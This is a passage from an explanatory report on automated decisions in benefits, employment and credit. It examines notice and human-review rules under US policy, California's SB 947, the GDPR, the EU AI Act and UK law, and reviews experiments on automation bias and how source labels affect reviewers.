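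Settlements and early rulings can also leave facts undecided. The Houston judge had to decide whether a claim could go forward and made no finding on how many teachers had wrong scores. None of the judgments can show whether hearing officers would have reversed more decisions if they had been told about the software, since no court compared outcomes with and without disclosure.

### Better hearings, or a better machine

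When Citron wrote in 2008, the problem was mostly fixed rules that programmers had got wrong. Colorado's benefits system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, which violated state and federal law, and asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits without telling them first.

Her remedy begins with an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind every small decision the software makes. The record lets an agency tell people why it cut their benefits, which it might not otherwise know. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding whenever they did so. Agencies would test their systems on invented cases before using them, let the public read the code, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

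The part about hearing officers works only if they know which findings came from a computer. She cites studies in which trained people examined automated suggestions more closely and people who had to account for their reliance showed less bias. Green's later review of the research suggests that the training would achieve less than she hoped. The audit trail avoids this weakness because an expert or a claimant's lawyer can use it even if the hearing officer defers to the machine.

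A broader proposal would create a legal right to contest any significant decision that AI makes or helps to make, against companies as well as agencies. Its supporters object that American proposals have focused on checking whole systems, through audits and impact assessments, and have neglected the individual. They can point to the Fair Credit Billing Act as a working model. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing need not pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must resolve the dispute by a deadline.

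Much of that right's value comes from making the card company bear the loss during the dispute, which gives it a reason to hurry. Under American copyright law, by contrast, an online platform usually removes material when a copyright owner complains, and the person who posted it must then object to get it back. A right to contest modeled on the copyright rule would let Ruth argue about her refusal while her rent went unpaid. Both models also rely on notice. Cardholders see the charge on a statement, but Ruth could not learn from her letter that she had an AI decision to contest.

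Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population; people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons; the state's duty to give reasoned, individual decisions; and harm to others. He finds that none of them justifies a general right. He argues that people are involved in every machine decision because they choose the data and design the system, so a demand for a human decision is a demand about when a person gets involved.

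One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which had an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People could enforce this right in court, within the technical limits of what such tools can predict.

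A score is calibrated if the predicted rate matches the actual one, so that among people given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the predicted outcome. In the earlier example of the fraud flag, a system that reported a 31% chance of fraud for the flagged claims would be calibrated, and 69 in every 100 people it flagged would be honest. Calibration protects people from a system that is wrong on average, but it does much less for an honest claimant whom an accurate system has flagged and who needs somebody to look at her payslips.

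Huq himself retells a story that supports the opposite view. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. One conscientious person discovered the mistake by looking into the result. Better testing might have made such errors rarer, but it would not have identified this result as an error.

People can't sue over a badly calibrated score unless they know about it, so lawsuits to enforce his right depend on notice, just as Citron's hearings do. A regulator with access to the system could check its calibration without a claimant.

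### Federal policy before and after April 2025

The federal government briefly adopted a rule close to what the defenders of notice want. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), a memorandum issued in March 2024 as M-24-10 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, required agencies to follow minimum practices whenever they used AI that affected people's rights or safety. It covered AI that only informed or influenced a decision, so the rules still applied when an official signed the decision.

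From December 2024, agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to, among other things, notify people when its use led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. They also had to provide human consideration and a remedy and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

Four months later, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucratic restrictions, while keeping minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. The National Law Review lists human oversight and "remedies or appeals for individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions" among those practices. The new memorandum therefore kept oversight and appeals but dropped the separate duty to notify the affected person and the opt-out.

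Agencies must still publish a list of their AI uses every year and report publicly when they exempt a high-impact use from the minimum practices. This helps journalists and researchers, but a claimant can't learn from a public list whether a system on it was used in her case. The new policy keeps the reviewers who determine *r* in the formula but removes one of the things that might raise *c*.

The practical loss is hard to judge because the old duty applied for only about four months, too short a time to show whether it produced more appeals or corrections. Constitutional due process and the notice rules of particular programmes still apply, but a good benefits letter can satisfy them without mentioning AI. The change leaves federal agencies offering a remedy for AI-enabled decisions without a general duty to tell people when they have received such a decision.

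### California's SB 947

In California, by contrast, Senate Bill 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Shortly before the signing, Tobey, Carr and Atleson wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other American state had such a ban. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

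The notice rules apply when an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), first requires a human to corroborate the output. The employer may not use the output for the decision if that person can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. When the employer tells the employee the outcome, it must also send a separate notice in plain language. The notice must say whom to contact and state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate.

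The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. For example, a warehouse system might recommend dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 47 minutes. If she learns that the idle time counted against her, she can reply that the scanner had lost its connection.

The Act's weak point is what it accepts as corroboration. The human can use personnel files or witness interviews, but also the same data that produced the output. A manager who opens the scanner log, sees the same 47-minute gap and confirms the recommendation has arguably complied. This is the double-counting problem from the fraud example, now with legal approval. The notice will state that a human corroborated the finding, although the manager only looked at the same data again, so the packer may reasonably conclude that there is no point in objecting.

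An earlier draft was stricter. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, describes a duty to investigate independently. Workers could also have obtained, on request, the system's actual output, the other information the employer had relied on and the vendor's name. The June version covered independent contractors, while the enacted one refers to employees. Uber and Lyft were among the many opponents.

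The year before, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required much wider notice. Employers would have had to warn workers at least 30 days before first using a system for employment decisions, keep a list of every system in use, and tell job applicants if software would help decide on their applications. Newsom vetoed it, objecting in a message reprinted in the committee's analysis to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 dropped the advance notice and the notice to applicants.

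The narrower rule has some merit, because employees have more reason to read a notice that comes with a dismissal than a warning that comes with every job. But many decisions fall outside it. The committee describes AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so drivers wrongly lost their bonuses. A lost bonus would trigger SB 947 only if it counted as discipline. Job applicants rejected by software get no notice under the Act.

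Employers also decide initially whether they relied on a system "primarily", a word that the Act does not define. An employer that considers the software just one influence among several will send no notice. In legal proceedings over the corroboration rules, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the Act requires the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees who already know about the system, but those who don't know have little reason to complain.

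The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, and public prosecutors can sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a court may also award damages. The Act provides no internal appeal. The notice gives the employee a person to contact, but that person does not have to reopen the decision. The Act takes effect on 1 July 2027.

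## European and British rules on who must be told

California requires notice to an employee only if the employer relied "primarily" on software, while the European Union's test is whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. That test comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018.

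### When software decides alone

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects, given in its preamble, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

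An organisation may still decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must supply its own safeguards. The non-binding preamble recommends that these include human intervention. Benefits agencies mostly act under a law, so Article 22 doesn't itself guarantee a human reviewer to someone like Ruth.

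Three other articles set out the duty to disclose. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what it holds. Each requires the organisation to say that it makes solely automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences.

Article 13 requires organisations to provide this information when they collect the data, so a lender can put it in a privacy notice that applicants click past before filling in the form. None of the three articles requires the refusal letter to mention software. According to Rijo, most people who discover an automated decision do so through their right of access under Article 15. That helps only those who already suspect enough to ask, and the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five residents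 did not know they had a right to human intervention.

The wording of Article 22 also leaves some doubt about who has to act first. It gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions, which could mean a right that each person must claim. Someone who doesn't know about the software can't claim that right. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's national privacy regulators instead read the article as a prohibition, which an organisation must follow even if nobody objects. The EU's Court of Justice has since taken the same view.

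### How a signature removes the duty

Suppose a lender in Dublin uses software that refuses every applicant with a score below 600 and automatically sends the refusal letter. Because the decision is solely automated, the lender must disclose the automation, and a rejected applicant can ask for a human to review the decision.

Suppose a lender hires somebody to check each automated refusal before the letter goes out. If that person really considers the application, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying. The applicant then has no right under that article to human intervention. The lender also has no specific duty to disclose the automation, because Articles 13 to 15 attach that duty to the decisions that Article 22 covers. This is reasonable if the check is good, since the applicant has already had the human attention she could otherwise have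 demanded. But she also does not get the notice that would have prompted her to ask how good the check was.

| Before the letter goes out | Solely automated? | Specific duty to disclose | Right to human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee clicks "confirm" unread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee studies the application | No | No | No |

The applicant may receive the same letter in all three cases.

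In all three cases, she can still ask for the data the lender holds about her, which should include the score, and have errors corrected. The lender must also tell her in general terms why it uses her data. But she loses the right to learn how the score was used to refuse her and to have someone reconsider the refusal.

The second row of the table covers the regulators' 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves every decision without considering it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider the relevant data.

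The lender applies this test, at least at first. If it regards a click as a review, its privacy notice will not mention automated decisions, and it will answer an access request by denying that it makes any. To dispute that, the applicant would need to know how long the employee spent on her file, what was on the screen and how often the employee disagrees with the software, but she has only her refusal letter. If five employees each work seven hours a day and together confirm 2,000 refusals daily, they spend an average of 63 seconds on each. Someone with those figures would have good reason for suspicion, although a minute is enough for some simple refusals.

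Regulators have tried to make "meaningful" more concrete. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a consultation on a draft in March 2025. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the draft requires assessors to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it. The checklist that the EDPS published for EU institutions gives more practical detail, including a maximum workload per shift, tests of how staff decide without the system, and deliberate errors inserted to see whether staff notice.

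Planted errors are particularly useful because they measure *s*, the share of wrong decisions that people catch at sign-off. If an organisation adds 50 wrong refusals to the day's files and staff stop six, *s* is about 12% for errors of that kind. The EDPS also suggests tracking how often staff override the system, but a low rate could mean either careless staff or good software. A high rate is also a concern, since the checklist treats a system that needs frequent correction as unfit for use.

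All of this evidence stays inside the organisation. A data protection authority can demand it in an investigation, but usually needs some reason to open one.

### Credit scores and drivers' accounts

The gap can also arise when two organisations are involved, as it did with the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency supplied the score and a general outline, kept the weights of the factors secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

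If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed the applicant a useful explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its logic, and the lender, which might have had that duty, didn't know the logic.

The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. If a lender's staff almost always follow the score, the agency that calculated it therefore has Article 22 duties of its own, even though an employee signs the refusal.

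How strongly a lender draws on a score is still a question of fact. In SCHUFA's case, a German court had already found that a bad score almost always led to refusal. An applicant to another lender knows only about her own refusal, which doesn't show how often that lender refuses people with bad scores.

The next case, C-203/22, concerned what a person can learn when Article 22 applies. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit inadequate. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later supplied pointed to good creditworthiness, which did not fit the refusal and so did little to explain it.

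On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Telling a customer how far different data would have changed the result may help more, for example that she would have been accepted with an income €200 higher. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. In *Loomis*, by contrast, nobody in the courtroom saw the weights. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the new standard three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

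The American litigants lacked this fuller notice, but a person still has to ask for it. A refusal over ten euros a month is odd enough to make someone ask, but a message like "We could not verify your earnings" is not.

The same problem of proof came up in disputes between ride-hailing companies and their drivers, and was eventually decided in the drivers' favour. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud sued in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the fraud signals before closing the accounts, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to information about the automated decisions. In parallel judgments it also ordered Uber and its rival Ola to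 disclose more about how their systems managed drivers.

The burden of proof probably helped the drivers most. The court expected Uber, which held the records, to show what its employees had done. An outsider can win on those terms without seeing the company's internal process. But she has to get to court first, and these drivers had backing from drivers' organisations and data rights campaigners.

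The Dutch regulator went further on 21 August 2026, when it published a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. It found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts without any human assessment, temporarily when it suspected fraud and permanently when ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about these automatic decisions. According to PPC Land, the regulator considers that telling a driver the account has been deactivated does not meet the duty to inform.

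The regulator says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, so neither finding is final. PPC Land's account doesn't divide the penalty between the two findings, so how much of it was for the failure to inform is unclear.

A group of 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French regulator. The file then moved to the Netherlands because Uber's headquarters are there. The drivers all knew that they had lost their income, which is much more than Ruth knows. Even so, the fine came about four years after the conduct ended and eight years after it began. The regulator found that no human had assessed the deactivations, but this does not establish how many of them were wrong, and the regulator has not published the number of drivers affected. The finding does show that an authority with investigative powers can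 establish facts that individual drivers have great difficulty proving.

### The AI Act's wider notice

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to inform people when those systems make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it still applies when a person signs off on the result. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

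Article 26(11) only requires the organisation to tell people that they are subject to the system. Under Article 86, someone whom a decision affects badly can also ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In Ruth's case, a good answer would reveal that the score came first and that the caseworker saw it, and might also reveal whether the caseworker had any independent evidence.

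Two limits narrow this considerably. The Act covers AI, and its definition leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Fixed formulas like those Australia uses in aged care could therefore fall outside it, even if they determine the outcome. A developer may also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The developer cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people, so most risk scores should still count as high-risk. For other systems, the developer makes a judgement much like the one lenders make about "meaningful" review. In its March 2026 position, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, wanted companies that claim the exemption to register their systems anyway, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*.

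Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The organisation using the system has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

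Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, and awareness may be the wrong remedy, given Green's doubts about training. The article also assumes that the reviewer sees the output, since nobody can interpret or reverse something they haven't seen. The blind review that DWP uses for benefit advances would be hard to reconcile with this assumption. An organisation that wanted both blind review and Article 14 oversight would probably need a caseworker who doesn't see the output and a second person who oversees the system with full information.

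Notices under the GDPR and the AI Act go to the affected person. Neither law requires an organisation to tell a tribunal that a score came before the refusal, so a judge will usually learn of the score only if the claimant knows about it and mentions it. The share of contested errors that reviewers reverse (*r*) therefore depends on the same notice as the share of errors that people contest (*c*).

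The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment to which the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't make much use of it sooner. Until then, a person harmed by an AI-assisted decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

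### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. It would also let an organisation treat a solely automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it.

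This second change matters more in practice. At present, a lender that could easily have used staff will struggle to argue that automation was *necessary* for the contract. Under the proposal, the option of using staff would no longer defeat that argument, so more organisations could lawfully decide by software alone.

The effect on notice is less obvious. Those decisions would still be solely automated, so the duty to disclose and the right to human intervention would still apply. An organisation would have less reason to employ somebody to click "confirm" and would have to disclose the software instead. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong refusals, a department with weak sign-off and no notice corrected 145. If it abolished sign-off and told people about the software, and objections tripled to 30% while reviewers still reversed half, it would correct 150. The similar result suggests that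 weak sign-off achieves little. The department with good sign-off corrected 525 and would lose most of those corrections by making the same change.

PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the Commission's proposal. The finding about inadequate information would probably have stood, because the proposal kept the disclosure duties for automated decisions.

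Governments at first rejected the rewrite. A compromise text from February 2026 deleted it and left Article 22 as it was. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the deletion. The rewrite returned in a different form in May, when the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a compromise text that put back the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions and kept the right to human intervention on the contract and consent grounds. But its preamble retained the Commission's main concession, that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also have taken. When several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

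The May text would also free some organisations from telling people things they can be expected to know already. The standard example is a craftsman and his clients. The exemption would not cover solely automated decisions, and the preamble rules it out for employers and public authorities. The text would also let an organisation refuse an access request if it can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. The preamble's examples include requests meant to adversely affect a court case. Requesting data to prepare an appeal is not abuse, but an organisation that would prefer not to answer could argue that it is. Because many people rely on access requests to discover automation, this change could matter more than the new wording of Article 22.

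In June the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, listed the GDPR changes it counted as simplifications. The list, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), did not include Article 22, which suggests that the presidency saw its version of the article as close to existing law. An agreement planned for that month then fell through after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a Czech industry association.

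National ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) describes a 179-page text whose most prominent changes for his readers concern cookies and the definition of personal data. The wording on automated decisions may have changed since May. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first.

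The position is not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applies. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which it expects to reach in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a joint draft from two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

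### Britain's new articles

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three special grounds for most solely automated decisions, but they still need one of a short list of justifications when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

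Article 22A puts the regulators' test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision of this kind. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

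The British rules protect people better than the EU rules in some respects. The safeguards cover decisions that a law authorises, including those of a benefits agency, whereas the EU's right to human intervention covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. The information also concerns decisions the organisation has taken about the person, so it is much closer to a sentence in Ruth's letter than a privacy notice is. But Britain also allows more organisations to decide by software alone, so whether people are better off overall depends on how many of them use the safeguards.

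These duties still apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. On DWP's account, an employee decides each request that the advances model refers, so those requests fall outside Article 22C. Article 22D also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The government is one of the largest users of automated decision systems, so it could end up defining when its own departments have to tell people about them.

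The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, addressed token review in AI guidance that predates the new articles. The ICO says reviewers should have the authority to override the system's recommendation and should weigh it against other information, including factors the system did not consider. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated. As in Amsterdam, the organisation must then produce the evidence. The ICO also asks organisations to plan for automation bias when they design a system and train its users.

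Ruth's caseworker found a real mismatch in her file and would probably pass this test. If so, a human took the decision, and Article 22C does not require the department to tell Ruth about the score, even though the score was the reason anyone opened her file.

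## Experiments on reviewers who are told, not told or misinformed about the source

The AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware that they may trust the output too much. In the 1990s, psychologists tested whether such awareness helps, in experiments where students used a joystick and a computer sometimes gave them bad instructions.

### An aid that everyone knew could fail

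Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half also had an aid that announced these events and displayed an instruction. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

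The researchers made the aid fail on 12 of the 100 events. On six of these it gave no prompt when the student should have acted, and a student who then did nothing made an error of omission. On the other six it displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and a student who obeyed made an error of commission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

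They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between belief and behaviour in a test with pilots. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the instructors had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone did not justify a shutdown.

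Students who used the aid still did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They handled about six fewer events correctly among the 12 on which the aid failed, but about 11 more among the other 88. At those rates, an aid that was wrong more than about 20% of the time would do more harm than good. People would probably trust a worse aid less, so the real threshold may be higher. Blind review involves the same tradeoff, because the reviewer avoids the machine's mistakes but also loses its help.

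These students were much better informed than anyone who reviewed Ruth's claim. They knew that a machine was advising them, that it made mistakes, and which instruments to check it against. The experiment therefore shows that people can still defer to a machine when they know it is advising them. It cannot show what happens when they aren't told, because no student thought the aid's instructions came from a person.

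### Deference that depends on the answer

Later experiments found that people follow a machine more readily when its advice matches their own views. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to judge teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The researchers then varied the teachers' ethnic background and found that people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

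When the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. They ran that study soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suspect that the scandal had made officials more wary. If so, awareness can change behaviour, although a national scandal makes a stronger impression than an on-screen notice.

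Dutch police officers did show selective deference. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining a recommendation did not change how much they trusted it.

A reviewer who defers selectively can catch some errors but is likely to miss others. Ruth's payslips already looked odd and the score matched that impression, so a caseworker who behaved like these officers would sign. The same caseworker might well override a high score on a file that looked ordinary.

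The largest experiment with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, and trained models to predict the results. Then 1,411 recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people as applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

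Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. They told users of the fair model that relying on it would not lead them to discriminate.

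The professionals followed both models equally, but only weakly. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The grades still shifted the results. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. A fairly specific warning about the model's fault did not prevent the fault from affecting the decisions.

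The warning may have had an effect, because everyone who used the generic model received it and might have followed the model more without it. The evidence for selective deference is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices, but no more strongly with a model than without one.

### The same advice under a different label

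To measure the effect of concealment, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only what people believe about its source. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who each examined eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half of the doctors believed that the advice came from an AI system, and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

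Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other doctors showed no clear difference. But the label did not significantly change either group's diagnoses. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under either label. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

In Ruth's case, this weakens both sides of the argument about notice. A reviewer who learns that a refusal came from software may think less of it and still uphold it. But the null result is imprecise. The estimated odds of a correct diagnosis differed by more than a third between the two labels, but with only two wrong suggestions per doctor, the researchers could not distinguish this from chance.

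A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice, and this time they rated advice labelled AI higher than advice labelled human. Opinions of AI advice can evidently move in either direction between similar experiments, so they are a poor guide to what people will do with a wrong answer, which the follow-up could not test.

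Other researchers have added a group that sees no source label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults advice on debt, saving and similar problems. Each piece came in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum, with the same facts and recommendation across styles. A third of participants saw correct labels, a third saw none and a third saw false ones.

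People already preferred the planner's style without labels, and correct labels changed only how well the advice seemed to fit the situation. False labels had more effect: AI-style advice scored higher for fit and overall quality when it was attributed to someone else. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a longer paper on the same experiment, reports that an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, and that style had broader effects than labels. Participants only rated the advice, none of which was deliberately wrong, so the experiment did not directly test whether people catch errors. The results do suggest that hiding the source has a limit, since readers may recognise a machine's prose without a label.

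*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring error detection. The researchers showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories and asked them to rate how logical each one was from one to five. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, and the comments were otherwise identical.

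| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, about 3.8 on average. So people who believed a human was the main author distinguished much less between good and bad reasoning. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less. The effect held among participants who correctly remembered their label. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to three language models, and the models' ratings hardly changed with the label.

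In this experiment, people who were given no label were as critical of the comments as people who were told that AI wrote them. People who believed a human wrote the comments were less critical. The second official in Ruth's department is in a position like theirs. The refusal carries a caseworker's name, so the official has good reason to assume that a person reasoned their way to it.

The two mixed labels also matter for how organisations word a notice. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas refined by a person. An organisation would naturally choose the first wording for a refusal that a caseworker signed after seeing a score, but participants who saw it were as lenient towards fallacies as those who saw "written by a human". California's notice to dismissed employees has to state both that the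 employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. On this evidence, the order and emphasis of those two statements could affect how critically people read the decision.

It is unclear why the label mattered so much for Nahar's participants and so little for Gaube's doctors. The doctors had to reach their own diagnosis, and a suggested diagnosis may have fixed their attention on the wrong feature regardless of its source. Nahar's participants, after a short introduction to fallacies, only had to find fault with someone else's argument. A reviewer who handles an objection does both kinds of work. She is like Nahar's participants when she reads the caseworker's reasons, but more like the doctors when she decides for herself what the payslips mean.

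### Advice from a model that is always wrong

Besides being told where advice comes from, people may learn from experience whether to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. For some, the adviser was a language model that always argued for the right answer, and for others it was one that always argued for the wrong answer.

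When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they soon adjusted, going along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not see the correct answer, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw proof of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, people also trusted a language model more than a human adviser, 83% against 65%, although the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well.

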